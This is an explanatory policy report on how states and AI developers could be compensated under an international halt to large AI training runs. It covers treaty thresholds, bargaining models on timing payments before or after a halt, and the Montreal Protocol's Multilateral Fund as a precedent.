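# Compensation for States and Developers under a Halt to AI Training: Fixing the Terms in Advance

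## What a halt to AI training would cost, and to whom

A halt to AI training is an international agreement to stop training AI models above a set scale, for a fixed or indefinite period. No such agreement is in force. Several groups of researchers have drafted one, mostly because they fear that companies will soon build systems nobody can control. Much of their work is on how the United States and China could each verify that the other had stopped. They have given less attention to money, but some companies and states would lose far more than others from a halt, including those whose signatures matter most.

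Governments could agree, before any halt begins, on a formula that calculates the sum owed from measurable facts. Or they could negotiate payment after a halt has started, when everyone can see who has lost what. Both approaches require some idea of what a halt stops, who loses by it and how much they lose.

### What stops and what keeps running

To train an AI model, a company uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust the model's internal numbers, often for months, until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer a question or write a program is called inference. Halt proposals forbid large training runs but allow most inference. As 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out, people could go on using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today even if developers stopped building more powerful models tomorrow.

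The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that AI far more capable than humans would probably end in human extinction. Developers have already exceeded this limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B roughly 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so neither company could legally repeat its run. A halt on these terms would restrict second-rank developers as well as the leaders.

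*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related legal text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a tighter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training of existing models. This would keep developers from continuing to improve old products through large amounts of extra training. The treaty's executive council could allow exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Parties would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips larger than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspectors. Both MIRI's agreement and the treaty also restrict some research, so the halt would affect laboratories that never ran a large training job.

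A working paper of October 2026 by more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposes a "hardwired pause", in which chipmakers would stop making chips that can train new models and make inference-only chips instead. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Holliday has in mind a pause of perhaps ten years. Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, an operation too big to disguise as something else.

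### Standby agreements and the kinds of payment

States would negotiate a standby agreement in advance, on the reasoning that a crisis leaves no time for drafting, and it would take effect only when they activated a halt. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the goal as preserving major governments' ability to restrain further development if they came to think it too dangerous. The paper adds that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors have to monitor even the small clusters of chips that could run it, and it judges it far less costly never to train such a model. Delaying a halt until then would therefore burden more people, including owners of small clusters whom an earlier halt would not have affected.

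Compensation is payment to a state or developer for what a halt makes it lose. If a company has spent $300 million on a training run and a halt stops the run a month before it finishes, repaying the $300 million is compensation. Cost-sharing means dividing the expense of carrying out a halt among the parties, whoever pays it first. For example, one state might pay to move its chips into monitored data centres, and the others might refund part of the bill. Benefit-sharing means giving parties money, computing power or access to AI models as a reason to join and stay. A country with no AI industry might get a data centre on its territory in return for signing.

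A single payment can serve more than one of these purposes, but each requires different evidence. Compensation requires proof of a loss, and cost-sharing requires receipts for the spending. Benefit-sharing requires neither, so it is easier to fix in advance, but it is also easier for a state that has given nothing up to demand.

### Who would lose

The leading developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, would lose their next models, and with them the money already spent on unfinished training runs, the work of research teams whose subject had become illegal, and the profits they expected from something better than they sell now. They would keep their income from existing models. Because everyone would stop together, they would also avoid most of the loss a company suffers when it holds back alone. As 80,000 Hours explains, such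 a company's rivals release better models and win over its customers, investors and best researchers.

A halt could even benefit these companies, since no newcomer could train a model to compete with theirs. Three of the people behind the hardwired pause warn in a Mint op-ed that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent them from exploiting their position. A compensation formula that included the loss of a developer's next model but left out the benefit of reduced competition would pay developers too much.

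How much developers lose also depends on what they can do with the computing power that a halt would free up. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown for one company, with 64% of its computing power going to research on more capable models and 19% to serving customers. The paper's proposal would cut the research share to 19% and raise the customer share to 51%. A full halt would go further in the same direction. The loss would be modest if customers bought nearly three times as much AI use at a price that covered the electricity and the chips, but large if the extra supply made prices collapse.

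Chipmakers and the owners of data centres face the same uncertainty, and the design of the halt matters a good deal to them. Under a FLOP ceiling, owners keep their chips and can rent them out for inference, though they may have to pay to move them. Under the hardwired pause, Nvidia's main kind of product goes out of production, and owners phase out their existing training chips as the inference-only replacements arrive, so working equipment becomes worthless, or nearly so, on a timetable set by treaty. A chipmaker with a good design for a chip built around one particular model might do better under the halt than before it. Such chips already exist but sell poorly because models go out of date so fast, and the op-ed predicts that a pause would make them much more attractive. Firms further back in the supply chain would lose or gain depending on how many of the new chips the world wanted.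 These include the Dutch company ASML, which alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for them.

The leading state's loss is harder to price. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Estimates of that lead depend on how it is measured. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from early December 2026, puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the lead in months matters less than the lead in hardware, and estimates that the United States has roughly nine times China's computing power for AI. He argues that this advantage becomes worth more as AI improves, because more chips mean more AI researchers and workers. On his view, the United States would keep part of its advantage during a halt,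 since its chips would still run existing models, but it could not use them to train better ones.

China, the main state trying to catch up with the United States, may gain from a halt. Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the two governments agree on joint control of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the scenario's creators think Beijing would accept partly because China is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. China would give up the hope of overtaking, and its companies would give up their next models like everyone else's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not build on American work, for instance by learning from the outputs of American models or copying methods that American companies have already proved. Because China's position depends so much on American progress,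 it would be worth less once the Americans stopped. It would be odd for a payment scheme to treat the two countries as equal losers.

States that hoped to enter later lose an option that was becoming expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that waits three years faces a price about 43 times as high. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly, and Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their proposed ceiling will be considerably more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. A late entrant could therefore still build something useful under a halt. Its claim is the weakest in accounting terms, because it has spent little and can't show what it would have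 built.

A middle-sized state may have more bargaining power than its finances suggest. Scher and colleagues think a deal between Washington and Beijing without worldwide enforcement would hold only until the next-closest country caught up, probably a couple of years. If they are right, a handful of middle-sized states could demand high compensation for joining. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, other countries can't do much with AI on their own, and their share of the benefits is a gesture the two powers could omit. The proposals differ, in effect, on whether these states could only ask for compensation or could also threaten to stay out, and the size of any fund for them depends on which view is right.

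### The sums involved

The cost of a single training run is large but manageable for a government. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for individual training programmes in the 2026 frontier class, and projections of one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. Most of a developer's spending goes to things other than the final run, so a payment for that run alone would leave most of the spending uncompensated.

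A developer may also have signed contracts for computing power years ahead. Suppose these contracts total $500 billion and the training run it has to abandon cost $500 million, a thousandth as much. Neither figure measures the loss from a halt. The developer could still use the contracted computing power to serve customers or perhaps resell it, and some of the contracts may allow it to cancel. But if a compensation formula refers to "investment in AI training" without defining it, the phrase could mean either figure.

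Market value is another measure of what a halt would cost. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it called in June for the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. In September, Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* described Anthropic and OpenAI as still competing for market dominance ahead of listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

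A share price includes the profits that investors expect from models nobody has trained yet. A halt would remove those profits but leave the profits from today's models, and any split of the trillion between the two is a guess. A stock market listing also changes the politics, because it spreads the loss from a few wealthy backers to pension funds and ordinary savers. Governments find it much harder to tell these investors that they knew the risk, and a listed company has to explain to its shareholders any agreement to give up future earnings without payment.

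### What the published proposals provide

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think the risk of extinction justifies them. The inducements they propose are for states, which could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join. If these inducements fail, sanctions may follow. A government that seizes chips or data centres may still owe the owners compensation under its own property law.

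The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site has the most definite financial clause, which covers the cost of running the system. Each party would pay into the budget of a new international agency on a scale derived from the one used for United Nations dues, with a floor and a ceiling set by the executive council. Parties could also make voluntary contributions for safety research and for helping member states with beneficial uses of safe AI, which is a small amount of benefit-sharing. The clause does not compensate developers for abandoned training runs or states for lost position. The treaty also allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A country that wants AI at all would therefore lose more by staying outside than by joining, so a drafter who relies on this exclusion needs less money for inducements.

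Plan A offers the most in benefits, and it needs the least compensation because it lets companies carry on. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, recommends this plan, under which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, existing companies train models in monitored data centres under a ceiling that both countries raise together, and they sell the results. The actual halt comes only in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth. The only large cash payment is a dividend to citizens, which starts at $25,000 a person a year in 2033. The summary describes no payment to developers, who would presumably have grown rich by then. The plan depends on enormous economic growth,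 so a halt in the next year or two would need other funding.

The op-ed on the hardwired pause mentions no payment to anyone. It relies on repeated dealings to keep states in the agreement, because a government that cheats gains now but loses the agreement later. It would also allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where declared research could still use training chips, which would soften the loss for universities and for states with serious research programmes.

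Proposals for the United States alone come closer to paying companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. If developers crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI faster. They are unsure that slowing down is worth it at all. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, is a temporary pause during which companies must spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers. The companies would receive no subsidy, but they could still earn money from those customers.

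### Where governments and companies stand in December 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI by regulation when Nautilus interviewed the proponents of a hardwired pause, and President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September for fear of losing ground to China. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not address the pace of development. The paper models the competition between laboratories and concludes that the accord will not slow it, because each company can still choose how much to spend on research, and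 that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold either. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) takes a similar view of contracts, arguing that a laboratory facing a stop over a decision worth years of work can withdraw, restructure or move abroad. Compensation would aim to reduce that temptation, though no plausible sum would restrain a company that expected to win the whole market.

The public is less hesitant. In early October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Companies have taken some costly steps on their own. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after finding how good Astra was at hacking.

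The leaders of AI developers still do not support a halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in September, but in a second essay on 30 November he described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He proposed that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown similar to Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

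ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its own companies without a Chinese agreement and probably keep its lead. It expects American developers to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. If Washington followed that advice and went first, any compensation would have to come from the American budget, since no other parties would share the bill.

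## Whether to settle payment before a halt or after it

Suppose two states would each gain 80 from a halt, in whatever unit they use to weigh safety against money. The state that leads in AI would lose 100 by stopping, and the follower would lose 20. Without a payment, the leader ends up 20 worse off and refuses, while the follower ends up 60 better off. Together they would gain 40, so a transfer from the follower could make the halt worthwhile for the leader too. The leader needs at least 20, and the follower can pay up to 60 before it would prefer no halt.

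The two states could settle that transfer before or after they learn which of them will lead. The joint gain is 40 either way, but the timing affects how hard they fight over it and how much of it remains.

### Before anyone knows who will lead

If each state has an even chance of leading, a halt without payment is worth 20 to each in expectation, the average of −20 for leading and 60 for following. A rule that the follower pays the leader 40 doesn't change this expected value, because each state is as likely to pay the 40 as to receive it. The same is true of a transfer of 20 or 60. Since neither state can gain by arguing for a higher or lower figure, they can choose on other grounds. A cautious state would probably choose 40, which leaves it with 20 whether it leads or follows.

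The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people who cannot foresee how a constitutional rule will affect them tend to ask whether it is fair. The political scientist Oran Young applied this idea, usually called the veil of uncertainty, to bargaining between states.

The limits of 20 and 60 still matter behind the veil, because the rule will still apply to the states after they learn their roles. A leader that received only 10, or a follower that had to pay 70, would be worse off than with no halt and would want to leave.

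Settling early also makes extortion harder. If governments negotiate a halt during a crisis, a state that can keep training while the others are frightened can demand nearly everything they would gain from its restraint. If a treaty already fixes the sum, that state has to break a promise before it can ask for more, though some states will. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, distinguishes bargaining over new benefits from threatening to stop cooperating in order to reopen an existing deal. His main examples of the second are the trade wars that the United States threatened against its partners. If a state does try to reopen the deal, the others can at least insist on the agreed figure. Fearon thinks that repeated negotiation inside a standing institution creates focal points, terms that each side expects the other to settle on, and that these can resolve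 disputes over shares.

### Once both sides know who leads

When the roles are clear, the acceptable range is still 20 to 60, but now the leader wants 60 and the follower wants 20. The 40 between them is the whole joint gain. If each state loses 5 for every month of delay, together they lose 10 a month, and the gain is gone after four months.

Fearon explains why sensible governments might let this happen. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, since each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon accepts that this explains how states enforce an agreement, but they first have to choose which agreement to enforce. The longer it will last, the more each state gains by getting the terms it prefers.

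In his model two states must pick one of two versions of a deal, and each prefers a different one. Both hold out, at a cost, until one gives in and accepts the version it likes less. Let the yearly benefit of cooperating be 1, of which the first state receives *x* under its preferred version and *y* under the other. Let *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> be the yearly costs of having no agreement, and *r* the rate at which both states discount the future. If the dispute isn't settled at once, the expected delay is

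(*x* − *y*) ÷ (*r* × [1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − (*x* − *y*)]).

As the discount rate *r* falls towards zero, governments care about later years almost as much as this one, and the expected delay grows without limit. In Fearon's illustration, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, both costs are 5 and *r* is 10% a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, the average delay is then one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. Cutting *r* to 5% would double the average delay.

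The same kind of stand-off fits the example closely. Suppose the only possible transfers are 20 and 60, and each state gives way at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. The stand-off then lasts four months on average, just long enough to use up the gain of 40. Agreeing in advance on even a range for the transfer would help. With a range of 30 to 50, the stand-off would last two months on average and the states would keep half the gain.

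Real negotiators can offer figures in between, and Fearon concedes that this may remove the delay. Models that let the sides offer any amount usually predict immediate agreement when both know everything about each other. The delay can return when each side is unsure what the other would accept, because a government that can bear going without a deal shows it by waiting. Washington and Beijing would probably face this uncertainty, since neither can see how much the other fears uncontrolled AI or needs the revenue.

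Fearon's historical evidence is suggestive, though he doesn't offer it as a full test. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued in a memo against giving up the arms race for little in return, since the Soviet economy could not match American output indefinitely. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only on the eve of the day the American side's authority from Congress ran out. A government with far more AI chips than its rival might well reason as Dulles did.

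The argument also counts against some early settlements. If a standby agreement is meant to last for decades, favorable payment terms are worth more to each side. Delay also does the parties less harm when there is no crisis, and in Fearon's formula, less harm from delay means a longer stand-off. Bargaining early helps to the extent that the parties are unsure what their roles will be, but otherwise does little.

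A short first term would help more reliably. Fearon finds that states settle faster when the gains from a deal will last only a limited time, as when central banks agree to prop up a currency. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed first period for a different reason, which is to give a new organisation time to work out when development could safely resume. If the payment clause covered only that period, the states would have less to bargain over. But they would have to bargain again at each renewal, when they would know exactly who was losing what. Finke adds that developers who expect a halt to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand.

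### Paying after training has stopped

Later bargaining, in the strict sense, begins after the halt is in force. By then the leader has stopped training and the follower is already benefiting, so the follower has little reason to settle payment quickly.

Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, studied this problem for tropical forests. An owner can cut the forest for profit, while a foreign buyer would pay to preserve it but doesn't want to use it. If they met only once, the buyer would pay immediately, because otherwise the owner would cut. This no longer holds when they meet repeatedly. If the owner were sure of payment next year, it would leave the trees alone this year, so the buyer could put off paying. But an owner who expected never to be paid would cut at once, so the buyer would rush to pay. Harstad shows that neither expectation can last. Instead, in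 each period the buyer pays with some probability and the owner cuts with some probability, so the forest may be cut even though both sides would have preferred a sale.

The two-state example fits this model. Resuming training is worth 20 to the leader, because it would recover 100 and give up 80. Keeping the halt is worth 60 to the follower. If the price is 40 and both states are patient, Harstad's formulas imply that the follower pays before the leader resumes only one time in three. At a price of 30 the chance rises to two in three, and at 50 it drops to about 12%. A leader that insists on a high price after stopping is therefore likely to get nothing and end the halt by resuming training.

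In Harstad's model, the seller can destroy the forest only once, which ends the game. A state that resumed training could stop again, although the model it had trained in the meantime would still exist. His result also depends on the buyer being free to avoid the negotiation. Otherwise, he notes, the two would agree at once. A drafter could therefore oblige all parties to negotiate payment by a set date after a halt begins, without fixing any sum. Renting the forest year by year, which resembles annual payments for a halt, fails in much the same way as buying it.

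Another remedy is for the party that wants the restraint to publish its terms before the owner has to decide. *Conservation Contracts for Exhaustible Resources* (Framstad and Harstad, 2016, unfinished draft) studies payment schedules set by a third party that extraction harms, so that each owner knows in advance what it earns by holding back. In Harstad's model, owners also gain by making the resource more profitable to use. A late settlement could similarly reward a developer for investing more before the halt.

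Promising compensation before a halt does little good if the money is not then paid. Harstad recounts how villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group. They received little of it and killed as many as 900 dolphins in retaliation.

### What the parties gain by waiting

An advantage of waiting is that the parties can see the losses before they pay for them. In the example, the leader's loss of 100 is a forecast. If customers buy up the computing power freed by the halt and the leader loses only 50, it gains 30 from the halt without any help, and the follower's fixed transfer of 40 is unnecessary. If the leader loses 130, it needs 50 to break even. The follower could afford that, but the halt fails because the agreed transfer is 10 too small.

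A pre-agreed formula can deal with both cases if it fixes a rule and leaves the amount open. Under one such rule, the follower pays half the difference between the two states' losses. Suppose the halt is worth 80 to each state and the follower loses 20. If the leader loses 100, the follower pays 40 and each state comes out 20 ahead. If the leader loses only 50, the payment is 15 and each comes out 45 ahead. If the leader loses 130, the payment is 55 and each comes out 5 ahead. At 150, the combined losses exceed the combined benefit, so each state ends up 5 short and neither has a reason to continue the halt. The rule therefore gives both states a reason to halt whenever the pair gains from it, at least while they value the halt equally.

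The weak point of settling payment before a halt is that someone has to measure the loss, and the leader wants the figure to be large. Waiting doesn't remove this difficulty, because states that bargain after a halt also disagree about the size of the losses, and they have no agreed method for measuring them.

Early talks may also fail to become serious. Fearon argues that governments don't bargain hard over terms they expect to be unenforceable. He suggests that American and Soviet arms talks in the 1950s were largely for show, partly because neither side could check the other's weapons. Reconnaissance satellites made checking possible in the early 1960s, which allowed serious talks on limiting missiles. Governments that doubt whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run have little reason to put effort into negotiating compensation for a halt. A drafter may need a credible inspection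 plan before finance ministries will consider the payment clause.

### How uncertain the ranking of the United States and China is

The case for settling early depends on neither side knowing whether it will lead, which doesn't describe the two countries well. Finke assumes a lasting American lead of about seven months, in line with ChinaTalk's estimate, and Parrack's count of computing power also puts the United States ahead.

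Nobody seems to have estimated the odds that the United States will still lead when a halt begins. For a halt within a year or two, they are surely well above even, and 90% seems a fair guess. The table shows how such odds change the example. State A is more likely to lead, and the last two columns show its expected result if the follower promises the leader 20 or 60.

| Chance that A leads | A's expected loss | A's net result, no payment | With 20 to the leader | With 60 to the leader |
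|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 80 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 90% | 92 | −12 | 4 | 36 |
| 100% | 100 | −20 | 0 | 40 |

If A has a 75% chance of leading, it is indifferent to a halt without payment. At 90%, its expected loss of 92 exceeds its gain of 80, so it will not sign even a standby agreement unless it is promised payment. A promise from the follower of anything between 20 and 60 would still satisfy both states, but they now care a great deal about the exact figure. Choosing 60 over 20 is worth nothing to A at even odds, 32 at 90%, and 40 when it is certain to lead. At 90%, then, most of the dispute that early settlement was supposed to avoid remains.

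The odds depend on how much time passes before anyone activates the agreement. The roles would be less certain under a standby agreement that might first take effect in 2035 than under one aimed at 2027. The odds also depend on what the United States does alone, since an American pause that China did not join would narrow the gap.

The two governments also have a better idea of which of them will lose more than of how large the losses will be. Washington can be fairly sure that it would be the recipient under a rule that pays the leader without knowing whether its loss will be nearer 50 or 130. A rule for measuring losses is therefore easier to agree on than a sum, though the likely recipient will always push for generous definitions.

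Early settlement may suit other states better. Several middle-sized states might become the runner-up that Scher and colleagues expect to undo a deal between the United States and China, but none of them can be sure of it now. The same is probably true of developers within one country, whose ranking can change with each new model.

### How the adequate payment changes during a halt

A payment that is large enough when a halt starts may be too small a year later. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause of up to 36 months between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops alone, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. In his calibration, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from spillovers from the leader's laboratories, which disappear as the gap closes.

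In a joint pause both countries stop training, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarts late in the pause therefore has far more computing power than one that cheats on the first day, and it needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. This catch-up time, which sets how long the leader has to respond, falls from 12 months to 5.74 over two years, although the visible gap between the countries never changes. Inspectors must then find cheating faster, and both countries pay for the extra monitoring.

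Gan assigns each country a payoff of 1.0 for racing and 2.5, before monitoring costs, for pausing. After those costs, the pause is worth 1.638 to each country at the start, 1.299 after one year and 0.699 after two. It falls below the value of racing at month 18.9, after which neither country would agree to continue the pause.

His game has no payments between the countries, but a payment can only redistribute their joint gain, so that gain limits what they could pay each other. The table below derives the limit from his figures. Its last column adds a payment to one of his variants, in which the leader would win 60% of the strategic control at stake in a race. Without a payment, the follower in this variant gains less from the pause, is more tempted to cheat, and would comply only until month 2.9. The column gives the smallest payment from leader to follower that would sustain the agreement,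 if the follower receives it at the end of a review period and only when both have complied.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Joint gain over racing, equal stakes | Payment needed, 60–40 stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.28 | none |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 24 | 5.74 | −0.60 | no payment is enough |

The payment needed at month 18 is about nine times the one needed at month 6. A sum fixed at signing would be wrong for most of the pause, so a drafter would do better with a payment schedule that rises over time, or with set dates for revising the sum.

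Here the leader pays the follower, the reverse of the first example. Gan's leader has more to lose if a race ends in catastrophe, so it gains more from stopping. In the first example, both states benefit equally from a halt, but the leader loses more profit. Negotiators would have to decide which description fits before they could say who owes whom, and each government would prefer the one under which it would be paid.

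The dates and sums are illustrations. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and the payments in the last column depend on those values. The payments also assume that the leader itself would need 12 months of secret work to cheat decisively, however late in the pause it began. The direction of change is more robust, since in every variant where he finds any time to respond, there is less of it at month 24 than at the start. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the last workable date in the equal-stakes version would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would move it to month 31.8, so spending on inspection may help the parties more late in a pause than larger transfers would.

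Gan also runs the game with much higher risks, taken from the AI Futures Project scenario behind his calibration, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With these risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart for the first six months, even after catching the follower cheating. Such a leader could hardly threaten to resume training if it weren't paid. Harstad's forest owner gets paid only because it might cut down the forest, so a government this afraid of a race has the strongest reason to get its payment agreed before it stops.

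## How the Montreal Protocol's fund fixed eligible costs in advance

Governments have used something close to a pre-agreed formula for chemicals since 1991. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricts substances that destroy the ozone layer, and its Multilateral Fund pays developing countries for the extra cost of giving them up. The fund's rules define which costs count, but governments still negotiate its budget every three years. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, pledges between 1991 and 2025 came to $5.14 billion, and by June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries.

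### Why China and India held out

The treaty's first limits fell mainly on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then the most common coolants. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person had ten extra years to comply and could increase their use in the meantime. These countries are called Article 5 parties, after the article that gives them the concession. The treaty also banned trade in the chemicals between members and non-members, to make it harder for a country to profit by staying out.

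China and India refused to sign the Montreal Protocol. Tieszen (2010), in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, draws on earlier histories of the negotiations to explain why. Unlike most poor countries, both had large CFC industries and enormous demand for goods that contained the chemicals. They argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should pay for most of the repair, and that they had poverty and disease to deal with first. Their bargaining position grew stronger as rich countries cut back, because developing countries then accounted for a growing share of the remaining emissions.

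The treaty's members agreed at their London meeting in 1990 to create the fund. The amendment that established it would not take effect until January 1992, so they set up an interim fund for 1991. China and India would join only with a commitment to raise the interim budget from $160 million to $240 million, and $240 million became the budget for 1991–1993.

Early estimates put the aid China and India would need at $1.4 billion and $1.964 billion, so the extra $80 million covered about 2.4% of the total. The more valuable concession was a standing rule that the fund would meet their agreed costs as these arose. Some Indians criticised their environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, for not using the country's leverage to get more. China had received $851 million by July 2009, a third of everything the fund had paid.

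Money was probably not the only reason they joined. Tieszen cites a study that calls the fund China's "dominant incentive", but also notes that outside the treaty, China could not have exported goods containing the banned chemicals to members. Nobody can say whether $240 million would have been enough without the trade ban. A halt that compensates its members would use the same combination of money and exclusion if it also kept non-members from owning AI chips, as the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site does.

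Everyone at the London talks knew who owned the CFC plants, so the parties did not negotiate behind a veil of uncertainty. China and India held out for three years, much as Fearon's model would predict for states that lose little by delay. But their deadlines were still years away, so the parties had time to write detailed cost rules before most factories had to change. A halt to AI training would not leave time for this unless the parties wrote the rules into a standby agreement.

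### From an eligible cost to a payment

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying compared with what the country would otherwise have spent. If a refrigerator factory needs new machinery costing $600,000 to use a different coolant, and the machinery saves $100,000 in electricity, the incremental cost is $500,000. The cost is "agreed" because the fund's committee has to accept the figure before anyone is paid.

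To limit arguments over individual claims, governments adopted a list of eligible costs. The *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, published by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, groups them by stage in the life of ozone-depleting chemicals. Companies that make the chemicals can claim for converting a plant, buying patents, retraining staff and building new capacity to replace what they lose. Manufacturers that use the chemicals in their products can claim for new equipment, research and higher running costs. Once the chemicals are in use, the fund pays to replace users' equipment early and to collect and recycle old chemicals.

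The list also covers "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of plants that made the banned substances. This is the closest the treaty comes to compensating for a shutdown. The committee may set a cut-off date, and plants built after it are not eligible. Owners can claim only for capacity they don't replace by making alternatives, so an owner who converts a plant receives the cost of conversion instead.

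Every applicant must choose the cheapest effective option and consider whether existing buildings and equipment have other uses. The committee deducts savings case by case and checks that nobody claims the same cost twice. Higher running costs count only during a transition period. Since the list is "indicative", the committee can accept an unforeseen cost if someone can identify and quantify it.

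The fund also caps what it will pay. The current caps apply to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. The Multilateral Fund (2025) gives these caps per kilogram of HFC that a factory uses. The table shows each cap and the resulting limit for a factory that gives up 50 tonnes.

| Type of factory | Cap per kg | Standard allowance for running costs, per kg | Limit for 50 tonnes |
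|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigerators | $13.76 | $5.75 | $688,000 |
| Commercial refrigeration | $16.50 | $5.50 | $825,000 |
| Residential air conditioning | $13.60 | $7.60 | $680,000 |
| Commercial air conditioning | $15.00 | $7.90 | $750,000 |
| Polyurethane foam | $9.00 | $5.20 | $450,000 |

Small factories pay more per kilogram to convert, so the committee allows them 32% above the cap in refrigeration and air conditioning and 40% in foam. It does not count a factory as small if a multinational corporation owns any part of it.

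Countries with very little consumption get simpler terms. A country that used between 15 and 40 tonnes of HFCs a year to service existing equipment can receive $145,000 for cutting its use by 10%, and one that used between 200 and 300 tonnes can receive $325,000. Above 360 tonnes, the fund pays up to $5.10 per kilogram, so a country cutting 1,000 tonnes could receive up to $5.1 million. Above 25,000 tonnes, the committee decides case by case.

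The fund keeps a running account for each larger country so that it does not pay twice for the same reduction. The account starts at a fixed tonnage, the "starting point", and falls by the reductions that each approved project covers. When it reaches zero, the country cannot claim for further cuts. A company can still claim a second time if the fund helped it replace CFCs with HFCs and it now has to replace the HFCs. The committee treats it like a company converting for the first time. An AI agreement that tightened its rules in stages could create the same kind of claim if owners first had to move their training chips into monitored centres and later had to scrap them.

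A factory that switched to HFCs with its own money before 2025 can still claim for the next conversion. Without this rule, every manufacturer would have had a reason to wait for a grant.

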